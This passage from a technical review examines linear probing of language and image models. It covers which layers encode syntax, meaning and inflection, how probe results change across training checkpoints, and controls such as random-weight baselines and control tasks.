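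Some of the peaks are also very small. Accuracy for tense stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11. Niu and colleagues mention a gap of 0.3 points, but this is the range over all these layers, and layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.1 points. Tense counts as a layer 9 feature because accuracy there was 0.2 points higher than at layer 6.

The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense and number arguably belong to grammar. If the three tasks on tense and number move to the syntax group, the semantic task peaks later than the syntactic one in ten of the 12 pairs and at the same layer in the other two. That would support the original claim much better, but it leaves only two semantic tasks, and accuracy on one of them never exceeds 65.2%.

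In Tenney and colleagues' data, how well the layers match the classical order of the eight tasks depends on the rule used to assign each task a layer. The expected layer correlates strongly with that order (0.933), but the centre of gravity, which averages the layer numbers using the probe's mixing weights, correlates only weakly (0.319, which could easily be chance). Niu and colleagues also found that the later a task comes in the classical order, the more evenly its gains are spread over the layers (order and unevenness correlate at −0.869). A task may therefore have a high expected layer because its gains are spread out rather than because the feature appears late.

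Assigning each task to the layer where its cumulative probe improves most would remove most of the order among the tasks. That layer is layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and no later than layer 4 for the other two. Layer 1 is the first layer where a word's vector can contain information about other words, so any task that depends on context is likely to benefit there. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another account equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

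They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and token for each sentence. They ran it on the ten tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the preferred layers after each of 30 rounds of training. The correlation with the supposed order was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense and 0.6 for tree depth. For swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another.

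The tokens that GridLoc weighted most were more stable. At nearly every layer, it gave the most weight to the verb or its ending for tense, and to the subject noun for the subject's number. The exception was tree depth, for which the probe weighted layer 3 most on average for prepositions and layer 7 for nouns. Information about these two parts of speech was therefore most useful at different layers, although both belong to the same stage of the classical order.

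In BERT, the layers where surface features are easiest to decode are lower than those for most other features, and syntactic information is concentrated in fewer layers than semantic information. On average, difficult tasks that need a lot of context continue to benefit from later layers. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that BERT has separate layers for syntax and meaning.

### Dutch and multilingual models

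The same rough order appears in Dutch. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) used edge probes on Dutch text to compare BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, with multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. In both models, part of speech, dependencies, names and coreference came in roughly the expected order. For part of speech and dependencies, the pattern was nearly the same in encyclopedia articles and news.

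The probes' mixing weights were highest for layers 5 to 9 of 12, and the peak always came earlier in multilingual BERT. De Vries and colleagues suggest that because multilingual BERT covers many languages and has a large vocabulary, it must start turning its general representations back into particular words sooner. The evidence for this is indirect, since mixing weights can also reflect the size of the activations.

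A single peak layer for part of speech can hide differences between word classes. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 probes, one for each layer of both models. All 26 were right for 85% of the words in the test set, so the differences between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words. Among these difficult words, pronouns, determiners and other closed classes became easier to identify up to about layer 6 and then stayed that way. Verbs kept getting easier over more layers than nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder in later layers.

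The predicted label for an individual word could also change back and forth across layers. The probes on BERTje labeled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly in the early layers, incorrectly as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again at the end. No single layer was best for all words, even though part of speech is supposed to be the first stage of the order.

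### Words and their endings in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended the layer sweep to 25 models and six languages. The models ranged from BERT to decoder models with about 8 billion parameters. Each probe took as input the activation of a word's last token and predicted either the word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, or its lexeme, the dictionary entry that "walk" and "walked" share.

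In English, linear probes predicted inflection with roughly 90–100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy was similar in Chinese, German, French and Russian, and slightly lower in Turkish. Lexeme accuracy was high near the input (80–100% in English) but fell with depth. The decline was steepest in BERT and similar models and smallest in the large decoder models. In Turkish, average lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Turkish words can take many endings, which makes many forms rare, and rare lexemes accounted for most of the errors.

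Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical form, which limits the words that can follow, and gradually move away from the identity of individual words. They acknowledge that part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since a lexeme probe has to choose among far more labels than an inflection probe, and any loss of clarity in the activations may therefore reduce its accuracy more. The curve for inflection is more trustworthy because the inflection probes did 40 to 60 percentage points better than probes trained on random labels for each word form, whereas the lexeme probes did hardly better than theirs.

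However, a flat curve makes it difficult to tell when a feature is first encoded, and the accuracy in later layers may only reflect what the first layers added to the residual stream. Li and Subramani found support for this explanation when they also probed the output of attention alone. Accuracy was lower at nearly every depth, especially for lexemes, where it dropped to about 20–40% in the middle layers, compared with 60–90% in the residual stream. Much of the information about a word thus seems to be carried forward in the residual stream rather than supplied again by attention.

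### How syntax trees form across layers

Part of speech and inflection belong to single words, whereas a syntax tree connects them. *Derivational Probing* (2025) asked which parts of the tree become decodable first. It used a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a matrix B that gives every pair of words a distance,

d(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two words. Training adjusts B so that this distance matches the number of links between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. To recover a tree, an algorithm joins all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of links that are correct.

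The study split each tree into a large-scale and a small-scale structure. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the large-scale structure consists of the links from "received" to "film", "reviews" and "from". The small-scale structure consists of links inside the phrases, such as the one between "positive" and "reviews". For each structure, the study trained cumulative probes on 40,000 single-clause sentences and computed the expected layer.

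In both the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, small phrases had lower expected layers than large-scale structure in every type of sentence tested. The study concludes that BERT builds trees from the bottom up. However, the distance between words in the sentence could matter more than their position in the tree. Links inside a short phrase usually join neighbouring words, while a verb and its object are often further apart, and the study did not separate the two factors.

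In GPT-2, a decoder model, the expected layers of the two parts were close together, so the same method and sentences gave a different order in a different kind of model. One possible reason is that each word in GPT-2 can draw only on the words before it. The vector for "film" is the same whatever verb follows, so GPT-2, unlike BERT, cannot refine it later using the rest of the clause.

The study also tested whether the timing matters for BERT's predictions. It used 1,000 sentence pairs that differed in whether the verb agreed with its subject, and checked which version BERT scored as more likely. When the models made mistakes, the large-scale structure tended to appear earlier than usual in the 12-layer model and later than usual in the 24-layer model. The study infers that there is a best range of layers for building this structure, but the models made only 16 and 17 mistakes, too few to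 support much of a conclusion, particularly as the shifts went in opposite directions.

### Comparing sentences without trained probes

A trained probe can learn patterns on its own, so some researchers compare the activations directly. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) did this for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also had a paraphrase of every original sentence.

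The score for comparing two sets measures whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are close neighbours in the other. It is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. For sentences with the same parts of speech, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of the last six tokens were joined end to end. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones and lower again at the last layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the score for paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

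Acevedo and colleagues then tried to separate syntax from meaning. For each sentence, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same parts of speech to get a syntactic direction, and averaged the activations of its translations into six languages to get a semantic direction. Syntax seemed easier to isolate than meaning. Removing the semantic direction hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, but removing the syntactic direction lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers.

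Two additional tests gave slightly different results. A linear probe for the sequence of parts of speech reached 85% accuracy at its best layer. Removing the syntactic direction reduced this to 10%, while removing the semantic direction did not change it. In the second test, a search through all the paraphrases ranked the correct one in the top three 85% of the time. Removing the semantic direction reduced this to 66%, but removing the syntactic direction raised it to 90%. The asymmetry may therefore depend on how similarity is measured, but both sets of tests support at least a partial separation of syntax and meaning.

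In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) also avoided trained probes, and they argue that the layers progress from syntax to meaning. Penn also worked on the 2022 reanalysis. For each token, the researchers tested whether the vectors that point in a similar direction are shorter or longer than the others. They call the token a repelling magnet if those vectors are shorter and an attracting magnet if they are longer. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and three newer decoder models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "of". The correlation between magnet strength and type of word was as high as 0.8 in early layers and declined with depth.

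To test what the magnets do, the researchers trained one copy of BERT to tag parts of speech and another to classify sentences as positive or negative, then set the vectors of strong magnets to zero. At layer 1, this reduced tagging accuracy to 7%, compared with 74% when they zeroed the same number of random tokens. Sentiment accuracy was 61% with the magnets zeroed and 78% with random tokens zeroed. At layer 12, zeroing the strong attracting magnets reduced sentiment accuracy to 70%, compared with 90% for random tokens. Tagging accuracy differed less, at 90% for the magnets and 93% for random tokens.

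The early result is striking, but this kind of damage may hurt tagging more than sentiment classification anyway, because only tagging requires a usable vector for every word. The late result is weaker evidence. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was 94.9% whether magnets or random tokens were removed, perhaps because the tagging model had few strong attracting magnets there. If so, the test could not show whether late layers matter for syntax.

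### Where the disagreements come from

Syntax is most often easiest to decode in the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Of the 56 probing studies that reported where performance was strongest, most named the middle layers, though they typically described syntax as stronger there rather than absent elsewhere. This agreement is partly about one family of models, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review. In addition, 69% of the papers studied only English.

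The studies in this section seem to disagree more than they do because they use "syntax" for different properties:

| Study | What it measured | Where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Jawahar and colleagues | Tree depth, main phrases and word order, from one token for the whole sentence | Layers 6 to 9 of 12 in BERT |
| *Derivational Probing* | Links in the dependency tree, from pairs of words | Levels off around the middle of BERT |
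| Acevedo and colleagues | Same sequence of parts of speech, from several tokens | High at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Function words versus content words, from vector lengths and angles | Early layers of five models |

The last two properties depend mostly on the words themselves. Tenney and colleagues' probes got most part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, so a sequence of parts of speech should be easy to recognise before the network has analysed any structure. Acevedo and colleagues point out that sentences with the same sequence can still have different structures. In their two examples, "with a spoon" describes how someone ate a mango, so it belongs with the verb, while "in the plot" describes a twist, so it belongs with the noun. High similarity in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3 is therefore compatible with BERT's trees becoming clear only in the middle layers.

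The choice of token explains another apparent conflict. Jawahar and colleagues found that tense became easier to decode up to layer 9, while Li and Subramani could decode inflection almost perfectly from the start, even in BERT. Li and Subramani probed the word that carries the ending, while Jawahar and colleagues probed the token at the start of the sentence, which contains no information about the verb until attention brings it there. The rise up to layer 9 probably shows when information about tense reaches that token, rather than when BERT first encodes it.

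Both sides of the dispute over Tenney and colleagues' results accept the same data but disagree about the dating rule and what it can mean. Differences between models are clearest when one study applies the same method to several of them, as *Derivational Probing* did with BERT and GPT-2 and the Dutch experiments did with BERTje and multilingual BERT. The difference between BERT and GPT-2 matters most for current systems, most of which are decoder models like GPT-2. It suggests that an order found in BERT may not carry over to them.

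## Measurements at successive stages of training

The layer sweeps in the previous sections mostly describe fully trained networks. Researchers repeat the sweep on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, to find out when a feature becomes decodable. This gives a result for each layer at each saved training step, where a step is one update of the network's weights.

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B at 16 layers and 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from the start of training, for a total of 592 probes per feature. Each probe had to distinguish between two versions of a sentence. He dated the emergence of each feature to the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70%.

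| Difference between the two sentences | Step at 70% | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning ("lied to protect" or "lied to humiliate") | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

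The last column shows the results for a classifier that receives only a list of the words in each sentence. The features this classifier detects better also appear earlier in training, so the order may mostly reflect how well single words predict each feature, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The order of the last two rows is also uncertain. The third feature appeared anywhere from step 4,000 to step 7,000, depending on how he split the data, and he tried only one split for the fourth.

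Probe accuracy for the first feature was about 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps. The amount of noise the probes tolerated fell by about three quarters over the same period, but as with the differences between layers, this reflected the scale of the activations. Corrected for scale, the tolerance rose slightly.

The layers where features are easiest to decode seem to settle early in training. In OLMo-2 1B, the third feature was clearest at layers 8 to 10 soon after it emerged, and this remained true as training continued. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) reports that the peak layers for different features emerged between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and changed little afterwards.

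### Refitted and fixed probes

Researchers can train a new probe at every checkpoint, as in the grid above, or train a probe at one checkpoint and reuse it at the others. The two methods give different results if the feature's direction in the activations changes during training.

Suppose the activations for past and present verbs form two round clouds of equal size, with centres four standard deviations apart. The best linear probe is then right 98% of the time. Further training turns the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else. A refitted probe still scores 98%, but the original probe uses only the separation along its own direction, which is now 4 × cos θ standard deviations. Its accuracy drops to 84% at 60 degrees and to 50%, or chance, at 90 degrees.

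Refitting can also compensate for stretching and shifting. If every activation h becomes h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant vector, then any probe score can be rewritten as

w·h + b = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′ + (b − w·A⁻¹c)

The right-hand side is another linear probe, with new weights and a new offset, that gives the same scores. A fixed probe may fail after such a change even though the feature is as linearly decodable as before.

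This drift can be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of fixed probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones with a matrix and a shift restored the probes in all nine cases, while a rotation alone undid about half of the drift. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found a larger role for rotation in Pythia-70m, a small language model. A description of layer 3 fitted at step 3,000 did worse at step 143,000 than predicting the average activation, but after a rotation it explained 73% of the variance.

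Training after the main run seems to move features less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured the direction of a safety-related feature before and after distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. The direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule, a probe that was not retrained should have kept 82–86% of the separation between the classes, but it kept 88–98%. The rule assumes that the activations for each class form round clouds of equal size, which real activations may not do. Directions for arbitrary groupings of the same prompts turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

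Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint shows when a feature becomes linearly decodable. Applying the final checkpoint's probe to earlier checkpoints shows when the feature reaches roughly its final direction, which may be much later. The network may still be able to use the feature at checkpoints where the final probe fails, because its later layers train at the same time and can adapt as the direction changes.

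Comparing probes trained at an earlier stage with probes refitted at a later one can separate drift from a real loss of decodability. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied both to six families of language models before and after post-training, the further training that follows the main run. At the last token of the prompt, probes from before post-training generally did worse than refitted ones, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. But in four of the families, refitted probes also lost accuracy on at least one set of texts, so drift explains only part of the decline in those cases.

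### What RoBERTa learned first

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) published an early study of language models over the course of training, *Probing Across Time*. They trained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter variant of BERT, for a million steps. They saved 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps plus extra ones during the first 12,800.

Only one of the five sets of tests used trained probes, which were linear classifiers for properties such as part of speech and grammatical links. Each classifier took a weighted sum of all the layers as input, so the results show change over training but not separately for each layer. The other four sets used the model's own predictions. For example, the model had to score a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, or fill the blank in "You can use ___ to bathe your dog".

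The model encoded linguistic information first, and the trained probes made 97% of their improvement within the first 20% of the model's training. The model took 36% of training to reach 97% of its best average score at choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and more than half to do so on most tests of facts and common sense. On many reasoning tests, it made no lasting improvement. It did no better than guessing when comparing the sizes of objects, and on sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns" it did best before any training.

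Some of the difference could come from the method, because the trained probes learned from labelled examples and the tests of facts used no trained probe. However, the grammatical sentence pairs used no trained probe either, and the model still learned them before most facts. The 97% threshold is relative to the best score on each test, so a test on which the model never improves can count as learned at step 0, as the one about the chicken would. The reasoning result applies to one small model from 2021, and much larger models have since learned to reason well.

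Models learned different kinds of knowledge in the same order when Liu and colleagues trained further models on only Wikipedia articles, only news or only stories. The choice of text most affected the learning of facts, which the model trained on stories learned very slowly. Increasing the amount of Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference, whereas a larger and more varied collection sped up learning.

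A pilot study also used probes with a hidden layer. Even on a RoBERTa with random weights, these scored much higher than linear probes, and in some cases almost as high as they did at any later checkpoint. In those cases, the probe can't show when the network learned the feature, because its score barely rises above where it started.

### Lower accuracy, higher selectivity

Li and Subramani made full grids for two larger models, OLMo-2-7B (steps 5,000 to 734,000) and Pythia-6.9B (steps 1 to 111,000). As in their layer sweeps, the probes predicted a word's inflection and its lemma. Inflection accuracy was high from the first checkpoint and improved only slightly. Lemma accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and fell with further training, but lemma selectivity gradually rose, especially in the middle and late layers. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus its accuracy on random labels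 for each word form.

Selectivity can rise while accuracy on the task falls if accuracy on the random labels falls more. For example, if lemma accuracy dropped from 95% to 80% and accuracy on the random labels dropped from 90% to 65%, selectivity would rise from 5 to 15 percentage points.

A probe can predict a random label only by recognising the exact word form, such as "walked", so the decline in its accuracy suggests that training makes the exact form harder to decode. The lemma probe also benefits from recognising the form, but it can use anything that "walk" and "walked" have in common, so its accuracy falls less. Li and Subramani conclude that the models move away from surface identity and get better at distinguishing linguistic features from arbitrary labels. Both curves fit the first conclusion, but the second is less certain because selectivity can rise without the lemma becoming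 easier to decode.

The same effect is easier to see with inflection. Accuracy hardly changed over the first few checkpoints while selectivity rose quickly, so most of the rise must come from the random labels becoming harder to predict. Pythia's weights are still almost random at step 1, and accuracy is probably high at that point because the probe learns which word forms are plural or past. A researcher using accuracy would conclude that inflection is present before the network has learned anything, while one using selectivity would conclude that it emerges over the first few checkpoints.

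### Relevant and irrelevant visual features

In image networks, too, some features are decodable before training and less decodable after it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one of these features while the other two were irrelevant to the task. They then compared linear probes on the upper layers of the trained networks with probes on the untrained networks.

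Colour, shape and texture could all be decoded above chance before training. Colour was the easiest, with perfect accuracy at AlexNet's last convolutional layer, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode, unless accuracy was already perfect. The irrelevant features became harder to decode but could still be decoded above chance.

In another experiment, two features each predicted the correct answer perfectly, so the network could solve the task with either. Colour became much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before training. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network.

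A network may even rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on lists of zeros and ones that contained a linear feature and an XOR feature. The network relied more on the linear feature even though it matched the correct answer only 80% of the time, while the XOR feature matched 90% of the time. Probes could decode the XOR feature reliably only when the network was using it.

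These experiments compare the beginning of training with the end, so they cannot show when the changes in between happened. But a rule that dates each feature to the first checkpoint where probe accuracy is above chance would date all three visual features to step 0, including those that became harder to decode during training.

### Following features with crosscoders

Probes need labels, and a refitted probe does not show whether the network still represents the feature in the same way. Sparse crosscoders address both problems. They extend sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few directions, to several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used them on the middle layer of three language models with about a billion parameters each. The crosscoder combines the activations x₁, x₂ and x₃ of three checkpoints on the same text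 into one list f of 16,384 numbers, then rebuilds each activation from that list:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + E₃x₃ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁, and likewise for x̂₂ and x̂₃

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets so that the rebuilt activations are accurate while few numbers in f are above zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, here meaning a learned pattern without a label. Every checkpoint has its own matrix D, so a feature can point in a different direction at each checkpoint and still count as the same feature.

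To find out which features matter, Bayazit and colleagues used sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. They estimated how much setting a feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the correct verb form towards the wrong one. This is the feature's indirect effect, IE. Its relative effect at checkpoint c is

|IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

For Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, some of the relative effects were:

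| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "man", even in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then levelled off. The important features continued to change, and features for grammatical classes mostly replaced features for particular tokens. A probe for whether the subject is plural could show no sign of this change if its accuracy stayed high. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features that responded to one language were joined or replaced by features shared between languages.

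However, the dates are coarse, because a feature that first matters at the 4-billion checkpoint could have become important at any point after 1 billion. The relative effect also does not measure the size of the effect, so Bayazit and colleagues first selected the features with the largest effects. They estimated these effects from gradients, which does not guarantee that the features cause the behaviour, and interpreted the features by hand. Covering every layer and checkpoint would require many more crosscoders, whereas linear probes take little enough compute to train by the hundred.

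### When the first checkpoint comes too late

A change that happens before the first saved checkpoint does not appear in the curve. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (November 2026) encountered this problem in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*. For each short text, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the activations of its nearest neighbours vary. They then used a random forest, instead of a linear probe, to predict this number from 46 properties of the text, such as its length and its share of nouns. This reverses the usual direction of probing, which predicts properties of the text from activations.

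In Apertus-8B, the text properties already explained 45% of the variation at a middle layer at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and they explained 44% after 15 trillion. Pythia-6.9B has much earlier checkpoints, and its figure rose from 20% at step 512 to 48% at step 8,000 and 51% at the end of training. Step 8,000 corresponds to about 17 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the number at the first Apertus checkpoint. Domenichelli and colleagues warn that checkpoints with such unequal coverage cannot establish a common point at which the relation emerges.

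The grid for OLMo-2-7B has the same problem because it starts at step 5,000. In the smaller OLMo-2 1B, probes for morally loaded words and for sentiment had passed 70% long before that step, so the larger model's flat inflection curve may begin after the most important change.

Researchers also need to convert steps to tokens before comparing models. One step covered about 127,000 tokens for RoBERTa and 2.1 million for OLMo-2 1B. The 200,000 steps in which RoBERTa's linguistic probes showed nearly all their improvement covered about 25 billion tokens. This is only three times as many as OLMo-2 1B processed in its first 4,000 steps.

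## Controls for what the probe learns by itself

A probe can be accurate on a network that has learned nothing. At the first Pythia checkpoint, when the weights were still almost random, probes could predict a word's inflection. To find out how much of a score comes from the probe, researchers probe networks with random weights, train probes on random labels, or measure how much a probe has to learn to reach its accuracy. In the language model ELMo, these controls give different answers about which layer encodes part of speech best.

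### How a probe can succeed on its own

The easiest way for a probe to learn a task by itself is to memorise words. Most English words usually have the same part of speech, so a list of each word's most frequent tag is right most of the time. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that such a list is 89.9% accurate on newspaper text. A probe can build this list from any vectors that let it tell words apart, even random ones. Zhang and Bowman's probe reached 90.2% on untrained word embeddings.

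How much a probe can memorise depends on its capacity. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 parts of speech has 46,080 weights. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises this to more than a million.

A probe with more weights than examples can also fit noise. Testing on new examples usually exposes this, but a probe can still score well by chance if the test set is small. With 300 test examples and two equally common labels, the accuracy of guessing has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the best of a dozen layers can easily score several points above 50%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports that a simple probe predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews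 were positive or negative, even though the BERT that processed the 300 sentences had random weights.

That result could be due to luck, but it could also arise because a layer with random weights can keep most of the information in its input even as it scrambles it. If the layer combines neighbouring words, a probe can learn to recognise particular combinations and store the label that goes with each.

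### Networks with random weights

The most direct check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Zhang and Bowman did this with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table gives the probes' part-of-speech accuracy, in percent, on an untrained network and on a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

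| Network | Labelled data for the probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | All | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Untrained | All | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| Trained | 1% | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Untrained | 1% | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |

With all the labelled data, the trained network's best layer was only about 3 points ahead of the untrained network's. With 1% of the data, it was almost 16 points ahead, and the untrained network did worse than the list of most frequent tags, which was then 81.8% accurate. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the probe on the untrained network memorising combinations of words, which takes many examples.

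When probes had to name a neighbouring word from a single activation, they did worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones. The trained networks' advantage at tagging therefore cannot come from retaining more information about the surrounding words.

The baseline also affects the layer at which a feature seems to appear. By the peak rule, part of speech appears at layer 1 of an untrained network, or at layer 0 if the probe has less data. Layer 1 also gave better part-of-speech results than layer 2 in most of the trained networks. Zhang and Bowman suggest that this pattern comes from the architecture of deep LSTMs, not necessarily from what training encourages.

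One random network is a single draw, and another might score higher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore turns the baseline into a statistical test. If m of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied this test to every layer of BERT. For part of speech, using 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. If we took the first layer above chance as the point where a feature appears, we would place both features at the start of the network. Comparison with random networks instead places part of speech in the middle layers and identifies no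 layer for sentiment.

The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about part of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and is still present after they pass through layers with random weights. Comparing against the baseline measures only what training added, and a test on so few sentences can miss a small addition.

Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. To study how Pythia-160m represents where places are, the same paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. This tested whether the later layers added to what the embeddings contained. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Randomising the embeddings as well would instead have tested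 whether the whole network had learned anything about location.

In some networks, training adds almost nothing that a probe can detect. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that designs molecules for properties such as size, polarity and resemblance to known drugs. Probes on an untrained network with the same architecture did essentially as well on every property. The network receives the atoms and bonds of each molecule as input, and these already reveal the properties. The probes had found real chemical information, so a control with random labels could not have shown that it didn't come from training.

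### Control tasks

Probing a random network shows what the architecture and the input provide, but not how much a probe memorises from the trained network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose measuring this with a second task that has no linguistic content. They give each word type a random label, drawn according to the frequencies of the real labels, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label whatever the context. They train the same kind of probe on these labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. They call the difference selectivity.

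Suppose the only labels are noun, verb and other, and the text consists of "They walk a dog" and "A walk helps". The random draw might give these labels:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| they | other | noun |
| walk (first sentence) | verb | other |
| a (both sentences) | other | verb |
| dog | noun | noun |
| walk (second sentence) | noun | other |
| helps | verb | noun |

The word "walk" has the same control label in every sentence, although its real label depends on the sentence. Grammar doesn't help the probe predict control labels such as noun for "they" and verb for "a", so it has to recognise each word and store its label. It can only guess the labels of words not in its training data. If 90% of the words in the test set occurred in training and the three labels are equally likely, the best expected accuracy on the control task is 90% plus a third of the remaining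 10%, or about 93%.

Hewitt and Liang applied this method to layer 1 of ELMo with 45 parts of speech. All figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
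| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so almost all of the extra capacity is useful only for memorising. Linear probes also memorise a lot, reaching 71.2% on the control task's random labels. Li and Subramani later compared the two types of probe on newer models and found that linear probes were usually more selective there too.

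Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to restrict the probes. Limiting the hidden layer to 10 units and training on fewer sentences both worked well for part of speech. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped, but took some searching to find. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it did not reliably help probes with hidden layers. It reduced the selectivity of probes with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping the probe's training early made little difference for part of speech.

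Selectivity can also reveal a difference between a trained layer and an untrained baseline when probe accuracy is nearly the same on both. A linear probe for part of speech was right 96.6% of the time on ELMo's layer 2 and 96.3% on an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's embeddings, but selectivity was 31.4 on layer 2 and 20.6 on the untrained network. A probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity, so Hewitt and Liang argue that it must get more of its accuracy from something else the network has learned.

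A probe with high selectivity is unlikely to have reached its score just by storing a label for each word, but low selectivity shows only that a probe could have done so. A control task for single words doesn't measure how well a probe memorises combinations of words, which was Zhang and Bowman's concern.

Some later descriptions of control tasks omit the rule that each word keeps its label. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises will help on new examples. Any probe will then score near chance, and subtracting that score changes almost nothing. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* uses random labels of this kind, and its average gain across the first layer was 26.71 percentage points in accuracy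 and 26.70 in selectivity. The paper acknowledges that its control does not measure probe capacity. This kind of control can still reveal mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training data.

### Description length

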